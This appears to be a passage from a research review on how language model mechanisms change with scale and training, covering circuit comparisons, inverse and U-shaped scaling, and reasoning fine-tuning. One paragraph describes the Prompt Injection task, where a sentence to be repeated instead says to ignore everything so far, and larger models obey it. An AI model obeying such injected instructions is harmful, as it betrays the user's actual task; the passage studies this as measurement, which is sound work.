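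In GPT-2 medium, some heads first make the model more likely to predict B, because B followed "all A are" earlier in the text. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in layer 11 then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end. The indirect-object algorithm also finds a repeated item and suppresses it.

| Model | Accuracy with letters | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19% | Erratic |
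| Pythia-160M | 0% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | Suppresses B at a different position |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | Suppresses B at a different position |

The mechanism for solving syllogisms recurs among models that can do the task, but the two smallest models have no stable version of it. Studying only those two would have told us little about how larger models solve syllogisms. Pythia-1B has the mechanism but does much worse than Pythia-410M, so having it does not guarantee accuracy. Further training on argumentative texts left the patterns in GPT-2 medium almost unchanged.

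It is less clear that the larger models started from nothing. Pythia-160M scores 0%, as would a model that only repeated the first premise and so always answered B. If the small models have this tendency, the larger ones have kept it and added a correction that outweighs it. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and the erratic patterns suggest the small models may be doing something messier.

Larger models may also add influences from outside the circuit. In GPT-2 medium, the circuit found using syllogisms written with letters was also necessary for syllogisms in ordinary words, but it could not restore performance by itself when the premises were false, as in "all people are blond". Other heads seem to bring in knowledge about the world. The contributions of different heads became more complicated as GPT-2 models grew, and the largest model did worse with letters but better with words.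 The researchers suspect that knowledge has more influence in larger models.

### Attention patterns and what the model needs

Trott's study of heads that attend to the preceding token has an advantage over most circuit comparisons because it includes nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott averaged the attention weight from every token to the one before it.

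Strong previous-token attention appeared at about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. It began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak in larger models. The curves of two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. Models of different sizes therefore seem to develop the same kind of head. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' answers depend on them.

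The two can differ considerably. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by their attention patterns in three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. One of them is OLMoE, which has 7 billion in total. Xu then disabled each group of heads on the indirect-object task. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
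|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different group matters most in each model. Xu found similar variation on three other tasks. In one, which asks where a person lives, disabling the five Pythia heads whose attention best fitted the task raised accuracy from 49% to 86%.

The three models may still use the same algorithm despite these results. The group of heads that does the most damage when disabled shows which step a model can least do without, and this depends on how many backups each step has. Heads that look unimportant in the table can still contribute to the answer. In Pythia, disabling the name movers alone slightly helped, but disabling them together with the S-inhibition heads made the model score the wrong name higher on average. In OLMoE, disabling the S-inhibition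 heads barely changed accuracy but cut the right name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

How Xu identified name movers also matters. Tigges and colleagues required a name mover to copy the name it attends to, whereas Xu only required it to attend to the right name. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the original work on the model's circuit.

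Even so, the three models react very differently to the same interventions, although they all almost always prefer the right name and use about the same number of parameters per token. If we compared a small model from one family with a large model from another, we could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of scale.

### Circuits that depend on architecture

The number of important heads may depend more on a model's design than on its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5. In Pythia, each attention head has its own values, which are the information it passes on from the positions it attends to. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share values, which saves memory. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, until each model had lost 80% of its performance.

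| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequences | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The shared facts are those that all the models in a family can recall. Venkatesh gives both one and eight as the number of heads the smallest Qwen model needs for factual recall.

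Circuit concentration differs much more between the two families, at every size, than between sizes within each family. Comparing only Pythia-160M with Qwen2.5-7B could therefore make it look as if circuits become more concentrated as models grow, when most of the difference is between families. The comparison does not show that shared values cause this difference, because the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts are also not entirely comparable, because removing one set of shared values in Qwen disrupts a whole group of heads.

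Another reason to doubt that one head carries out each task in Qwen is that the critical head for names and facts in the two larger models is in the first layer. Xu found that disabling five random heads in OLMo's first layer reduced accuracy at continuing sequences by an average of 57.5 points, probably because that layer does basic processing of the input. Disabling the critical head in Qwen may also disrupt basic processing, and Venkatesh's control heads do not rule this out because they were in other layers.

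These counts are consistent with the larger circuits that Tigges and colleagues found in larger Pythia models. Their circuits contain enough parts to preserve performance, while Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be removed to destroy it. A circuit with many useful parts can still fail when it loses one of them.

### One task, several circuits

All these comparisons assume that each task has a single circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote variants of each task, for example with three names instead of two or with letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and measured how well it worked on another. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse on the second variant than that variant's own circuit, by more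 than chance variation could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All pairs of variants** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. About three quarters of the pairs come from the task with items in boxes, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

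As with Gemma's attention heads on sums of different lengths, if a circuit for one variant of a task fails on another, that does not prove that the model uses a different algorithm. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth. The model may retrieve both items in the same way but with different heads. A comparison of a small and a large model therefore has to use the same variant of the task for both.

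A high faithfulness score also does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and looked for one circuit in Llama. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and most of its connections also appeared in one or both of the circuits for the separate tasks. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

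This makes the larger circuits in larger Pythia models harder to interpret. The additional heads may share the old roles, as Tigges and colleagues suggest. But the search would also return one larger circuit with a good score if a larger model had learned a second mechanism for some of the sentences. For the indirect-object task, the level shares are evidence against a second mechanism, but the group did not make the same check for the other three tasks.

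Researchers could look for such additions by grouping the examples before they search for circuits. Rai and colleagues grouped them by which connections mattered for each example. Their method largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. On the other pairs, it did not consistently find more structure than a random grouping, so it may miss a new mechanism that overlaps heavily with the old one.

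## Does falling and then rising accuracy show a change of strategy?

Measuring accuracy is much easier than finding a circuit. On some tasks, accuracy falls as models grow, then rises again in still larger ones, which looks like a change of strategy. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice*, a 2023 survey, infers from this pattern that small and very large models may make their predictions "with different internal mechanisms".

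Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models do worse on a task, U-shaped scaling when accuracy then recovers at still larger sizes, and inverted-U scaling when accuracy rises first and then falls.

### A contest for tasks that larger models get wrong

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions with answers, along with results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organizers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder to win with questions that tripped up only one series of models. They also had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and at least 98% of these answers matched the official ones. This check matters because marking wrong answers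 as right can also produce inverse scaling.

The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes. None met the criteria for a first or second prize, in many cases because they did not sufficiently show that the failure would matter in the real world. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the failures they found:

- Memorized text overrides the instructions. In Memo Trap, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ends in "heavy", but larger models prefer "fonder".
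- The model imitates mistakes that are common in its training text, such as errors in logic.
- The task resembles an easier one, and the model does the easier one instead. McKenzie and colleagues call this a distractor task.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

The third cause applies to NeQA, a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions with the word "not" added. One question is what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The right answer is "pigeon", but a model that ignores "not" will choose "dog", and it will make this mistake more reliably the better it has learned that beagles are dogs.

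Hindsight Neglect illustrates the fourth cause. The model has to decide whether someone was right to take a bet. In the final question, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won. On average the bet loses

0.94 × $50 − 0.06 × $5 = $46.70

so he was wrong to take it. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which everyone who made a good bet won and everyone who made a bad one lost. The rule "it was right if he won" fits all ten examples and gives the wrong answer for David. The smallest models guessed at random, while many larger ones did worse than chance.

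### The trend reverses in larger models

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose with model size. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on one, accuracy rose at every size.

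The table shows percent accuracy on seven of the tasks. The last two columns are for the largest model given one solved example, first without and then with written reasoning.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, one example | 540B, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 | 62 | 89 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 | 87 | 97 |
| Rounding to significant figures | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 | 73 | 33 |
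| Memo Trap | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 | 66 | 83 |
| Modus Tollens (a rule of logic) | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 | 78 | 100 |
| Redefined symbols | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 | 65 | 71 |
| Breaking a repeated pattern | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The largest model can still do poorly on a task with U-shaped scaling. In four of the six U-shaped tasks, including NeQA and Memo Trap, it did worse than the smallest. The models also differed in training data as well as size, with the smallest trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion.

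When Wei and colleagues put a randomly chosen solved example before each question, the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. The choice of example mattered on the pattern task, where the largest model got 24% right with random examples but almost none with the single fixed example used in the table. Adding written reasoning to the fixed example helped on most tasks but more than halved accuracy on rounding.

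The Modus Tollens curve is the most dramatic but perhaps the least informative, because every question asks whether a conclusion follows and the correct answer is always "yes". A model therefore gets 100% if it always answers "yes" and 0% if it always answers "no". McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy on this task changed direction several times while a single model was training. They suspect that small shifts in the model's bias toward one word changed the score a lot.

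These results describe models from 2022 and earlier. GPT-4 (2023) was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the eleven tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores were nearly perfect on the two tasks with misleading examples, one of which is Hindsight Neglect. Claude Sonnet 4 still did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned before answering than when it answered immediately. The three are reasoning models and differ from PaLM in training as well as size, so their success does not show that size alone was responsible.

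Inverse scaling also persists. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares larger and smaller vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It reports inverse scaling in at least three of four model families for each of 13 kinds of test question, including jigsaws and reasoning about several views of a scene.

### The distractor-task hypothesis

Wei and colleagues extend the idea of a distractor task to all 11 winners and use it to explain the U shape. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task, which gives wrong answers, so their accuracy falls. Large models ignore the distractor and do the real task. On NeQA, the distractor task is to answer the question as if "not" were missing. On Hindsight Neglect, it is to report whether the person won.

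A small calculation shows how this produces the curve. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that the shortcut always leads to the wrong one. A model follows the shortcut on a share s of the questions, uses the right method on a share t, and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = t + 0.5 × (1 − s − t)

| Model | Shortcut (s) | Right method (t) | Guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
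| Small | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 87.5% |

The formula simplifies to 0.5 × (1 + t − s), so accuracy depends only on the difference between t and s. The medium model would also get 25% if it followed the shortcut on half the questions and never used the right method. The large model would also get 87.5% if it never followed the shortcut and used the right method on three quarters of the questions. Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 25% does show that the medium model is systematically biased toward wrong answers. However, we can't tell from the large model's 87.5% whether the shortcut still produces any of its answers.

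The hypothesis is plausible, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it. They point out that measuring the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks may help each other as well as compete.

### Three changes that produce the same curve

Even if we knew s and t, they would count only which procedure determines the answer, and a shortcut that no longer determines any answers may still be at work inside the model. In the beagle question, suppose that a medium-sized model gives "dog" a logit 2 higher than "pigeon", and that a large model gives "pigeon" a logit 2 higher than "dog". At least three different changes could explain this:

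- The shortcut is gone, and a new method contributes 2 in favour of "pigeon". The old mechanism has been replaced.
- The shortcut still contributes 2 in favour of "dog", but a new method contributes 4 in favour of "pigeon". The old mechanism has been outweighed.
- The model still works out that a beagle is a dog, and a new step then reverses the preference because the question contains "not". The old mechanism has been extended.

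*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that fits the third possibility. The paper divided NeQA into two skills, answering the original question and detecting negation. In GPT-3 models and a further-trained series based on them, accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily with size, while the ability to detect negation stayed low and then rose suddenly. Before that rise, a model gives the same answer with or without "not", so learning more answers to the original questions lowers its score on the negated ones. Once the model can detect negation, the same knowledge raises its score.

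Suppose that a model answers a share q of the original questions correctly and gives the opposite answer whenever it notices the negation, which it does on a share n of the questions. If the two skills are independent, then

accuracy on negated questions = nq + (1 − n)(1 − q)

If q rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1, while n stays at 0 for the first two models and jumps to 0.875 for the third, the accuracies are 50%, 25% and 87.5%, as in the table for the distractor task. In this version, no skill gets worse and the model never abandons a strategy.

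The timing of the second skill also explains why the same task can produce different curves. A model family shows inverse scaling if all its models come before the transition, rising accuracy if they all come after it, and a U-shaped curve if the family spans it. Zhang and colleagues got all three curves from GPT-3 by changing only the prompt: inverse with the plain question, U-shaped with a hint, and rising with solved examples that included written reasoning.

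A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so poor accuracy with one prompt does not show that the model lacks the right method. For example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model got 33% of NeQA questions right with one solved example in the prompt. Adding reasoning to that example raised its accuracy to 69%.

But Zhang and colleagues measured the two skills only through the models' answers, so a model's success at both does not prove that it combines them to answer a negated question. It could have learned a separate way of answering such questions. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions because larger models did better on the original versions, which makes the pattern of falling and then rising accuracy easier to see.

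### The internal test that could decide

Researchers could distinguish the three changes by disabling the old and new mechanisms separately in the large model. For the beagle question, the predictions are:

| What happened to the old mechanism | Disable the new part | Disable the old part |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | The model guesses | There is nothing to disable |
| Outweighed | "Dog" leads by 2 | "Pigeon" leads by 4 |
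| Extended | "Dog" leads by 2 | The model guesses, because there is no preference to reverse |

To tell whether a mechanism was outweighed or extended, researchers have to disable the part that links beagles with dogs as well as the new part.

Researchers could find these parts by using activation patching between two versions of a question that differ only in the word "not". They would also have to check for shared parts and backups.

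The closest evidence comes from the syllogisms that Kim and colleagues studied. Accuracy in the three smallest Pythia models also fell and then rose. GPT-2 medium gets the right answer by suppressing a wrong one that some of its heads promote. A model that answers correctly can therefore still contain a mechanism that promotes the wrong answer, though it is not known whether smaller models rely on the same mechanism.

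### Averages over easy and hard questions

A single accuracy figure can also hide opposite trends on different questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six sets of multiple-choice questions on which accuracy barely changes with training compute and then rises sharply. One was MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions on academic and general knowledge, which they sorted into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by

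−(1 − probability given to the right answer)²

which captures improvements too small to change the model's choice. On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again. The early changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly moved until both groups began to improve.

Some invented accuracies, in percent, show how this works:

| Questions | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
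|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Hard | 25 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Half easy, half hard | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 70 |
| One quarter easy, three quarters hard | 26 | 19 | 24 | 65 |

The four models' overall accuracy curve is flat and then jumps when the test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, but it is U-shaped when more of the questions are hard. Its shape therefore depends partly on the mix of questions in the test.

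Wu and Lo attribute the U shape on hard questions to distractor tasks and compare the curve for easy questions to double descent. They illustrate a distractor with a question about where heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 18% and gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the negation. But they also gave 29% to another wrong answer, so missing the negation cannot be the whole explanation.

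The way the questions were sorted may create part of the pattern. Wu and Lo rated each question's difficulty by the average score of the models below the size at which overall accuracy starts to rise sharply. If the smallest of these models are close to guessing, the somewhat larger ones must have done worse than guessing on questions with a very low average. Models above that size did not affect the sorting, so their scores on these questions would tend to move back towards the average even without a change of strategy. The sorting does not readily explain why scores on easy questions start to fall below that size.

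### Improvements that later do harm

Prompt Injection, one of the prize-winning tasks, shows inverted-U scaling. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalize sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. The last sentence is an instruction, for example to ignore everything so far and list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models cannot do the basic task. Performance improves as somewhat larger models learn to repeat the sentence, then gets worse beyond about 10²¹ training operations because the models start to obey the inserted instruction.

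The later decline does not show that the larger models have lost the ability to repeat a sentence. More likely, they have become better at following instructions, and this newer ability outweighs the older one. The task also measures loss instead of accuracy, so part of the decline could come from larger models being more confident in wrong answers that smaller models already favoured.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

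Accuracy can also fall as a single model writes more reasoning. Gema and colleagues call this inverse scaling in test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The model's parameters don't change as it writes, so this decline cannot come from training that deleted a mechanism.

In one task, the prompt mentions a board game and a video game, adds irrelevant statements such as a 13% probability that they are imported, and asks how many games there are. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2. When allowed about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, it considered 2 but answered 26, which is 13 × 2. Across many such questions, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less.

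A variant of this task suggests that a shortcut and the right method can exist in the same model. The researchers worded trivial questions like famous puzzles. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often tried to solve the famous puzzle instead. Adding more irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize. The extra sentences could not have taught the model to count rooms, so it must already have been able to.

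Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, the same model's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as its reasoning budget grew. The researchers suggest that several strategies were competing, but this is again an inference from the shape of the accuracy curve.

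The effect of length is hard to isolate because a model may write more when it has already gone wrong. In one set-up, Gema and colleagues collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The experiments in which the researchers set the reasoning allowance themselves are better evidence of cause. In those, Claude Opus 4 showed a clear decline on this task, but R1 did not.

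Further training can change how reasoning length affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy fell sharply as it reasoned longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalized unnecessary length, the model's accuracy rose with reasoning length until it peaked at 77.1%, at only about 35–40 tokens.

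## What does training for reasoning change inside the model?

Further training doesn't add or remove attention heads or neurons, so researchers can compare a model part by part before and after it. They made the earliest detailed comparisons on ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset.

### The same circuit with more heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each model read a list of objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on this unrelated task from 66% to 82%.

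In LLaMA-7B, researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group seems to gather information about the structure of the list. The second works out the position of the right object, the third passes this position to the end of the text, and the fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name. To confirm that the two middle groups carry a position, the researchers copied their outputs from a run in which the answer was the third object into a run with a different list. The model then tended to name the third object in the new list.

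They next replaced the outputs of all other attention heads with averages, using the same 72 heads in every model:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit still works after fine-tuning. In Goat, it is more accurate than the full LLaMA-7B. Of the 16 points of accuracy Goat gained, 7 remain when only the old heads are active, and the other 9 depend on heads outside the old circuit. The MLPs stayed active throughout, so some of the 7 points may come from them. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning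 extended this mechanism.

The researchers also copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B as it processed the same list. Copying the outputs of the fourth group of heads raised LLaMA to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. But those outputs already contain the name of the chosen object, so this is weak evidence about where the improvement begins. Copying the third group's outputs is more informative because they mainly carry a position. This also raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that fine-tuning gave the later heads better information about which position to attend to.

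### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some directly from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they took a model that could count one letter and fine-tuned it to count another.

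Suppose a model that can already count a's is fine-tuned to count b's, and every fine-tuning example contains exactly two more b's than a's. The model can answer these examples correctly by counting the a's and adding 2. This gives the right answer, 5, for a string with three a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with three a's and one b, where the right answer is 1. Jain and colleagues call such an added step a wrapper.

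Researchers used three tests to find out whether a model still had its old ability after fine-tuning. Removing a few weights or neurons made the model use it again. A simple classifier could still read the old answer from the model's internal values. And when a model seemed to have lost an ability, a few steps of training on some of the original data restored it. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities, and warn that unrelated fine-tuning could therefore undo a model's safety training.

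In the counting example, the wrapper uses the old count, so the mechanism has been extended. But this conclusion may depend on how strongly the training changes the model. Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning in which each update is often 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining, and they mostly used tasks for which the model already had a relevant ability.

### Three claims about reasoning models

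Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, distillation, or both. In reinforcement learning, the model writes solutions to problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. Either method often starts from a base model, which has had only pretraining.

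People who say that such training teaches a model something new may mean any of three things:

- New scheduling: the model uses abilities it already had, but at better moments.
- New components: heads or neurons that contributed little to a task now contribute more.
- New algorithms: the model carries out a procedure that the base model had no mechanism for.

Goat has new components for tracking objects but no new algorithm. A model that has learned to check its work more often has changed when it runs those checks, but it may have no new components or algorithm.

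### Steering a base model towards reasoning

The best evidence that training for reasoning teaches a model when to use skills it already has comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5–15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then looked for a steering vector for each kind, which is a direction that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its residual stream.

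Next, the base model generated the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal values to identify which kind of step should come next, then added the vector for that kind of step to the base model. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last column shows the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that steering closed.

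| Base model | Trained by | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
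| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Across three problem sets, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. In the reinforcement learning models, it affected only 5–12% of tokens, too few for the vectors to have supplied the answers. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the right kind of step with a random one in two models, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to 20–28%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones.

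The first conclusion is stronger than the second. Steering can fail because the base model lacks a kind of step or, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not find the right vector for it. The two averages are also not quite comparable, because most of the distilled models started from different base models than those trained by reinforcement learning, and one distilled model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had a much larger gap to close than the rest. The fairest comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which come from the same base model and reach similar accuracy. Steering closed 60% of the gap on MATH500 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 15% for the distilled one.

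Even for reinforcement learning, about half the gap on the two harder sets of problems remains unexplained in the 7B and 32B models. The base model can carry out many of the steps when the reasoning model decides which to take and when, but the experiment does not establish that the reasoning model uses the same circuits for them.

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop, write "Wait" and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at this step in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on text from its distilled version, recorded its internal values about 8–13 tokens before each case of backtracking, and calculated a steering vector from those values.

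Adding this vector, which was calculated from the base model, made the distilled model backtrack more but had no such effect on the base model. A vector calculated from the distilled model pointed in a similar direction and also failed to make the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something relevant, and distillation taught the model to respond to it by backtracking. Much of the mechanism is still unknown, because the direction was often active without backtracking and sometimes inactive when backtracking occurred.

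Training seems to have created a new link from the representation to the behaviour, so it did more than change when the model uses an ability it already had. This fits Venhoff's results for the same pair of models, in which steering the base model closed almost none of the gap between them.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes scheduling over a whole solution, treating a model's internal values as moving between a small number of states as it writes. In models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning for reasoning made the pattern of moves between these states more differentiated. Transplanting this pattern into base models improved their results on hard problems.

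### Many attempts at the same problem

Another way to find out what a base model can already do is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, researchers collect n answers to a problem, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers)

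With 10 answers, of which 2 are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those choices include no correct answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose that a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B:

| Attempts | Base, problem A | Base, problem B | Base, average | Trained, average |
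|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning and tested it on 821 new mathematics problems:

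| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model does not seem to have succeeded by lucky guessing, because when researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, they found correct reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without giving the model new reasoning abilities.

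Base models do not always lead. After training with another reinforcement learning method, Reinforce++, Qwen2.5-7B reached a pass@256 of 69.7% on the same 821 problems, slightly above the base model. In a group of coding problems, a trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. Such small differences could be due to chance.

A more important objection is that longer or better training might eventually take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues leave this possibility open, and 450 steps are too few to rule it out. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, can take a model beyond its base.

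By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7B model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they plotted, so it could solve problems that the base model did not solve in the same number of attempts.

Pass@k measures behaviour, so it cannot show what changed inside the model. On a problem that takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, but has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds in 82% of attempts. The base model could already solve the problem as measured by pass@256, but the large gain in reliability might still come from better scheduling, extra heads or a different algorithm for the steps.

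A fall in pass@256 is equally ambiguous, because the trained model may have lost a method or may still have it but almost never use it. Jain's tests could distinguish these cases. If a little further training quickly restored the lost solutions, the model probably still had the method.

### Heads that appear during training

The main evidence for new components comes from *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), which compares the circuits of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters before and after training. The paper calls a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

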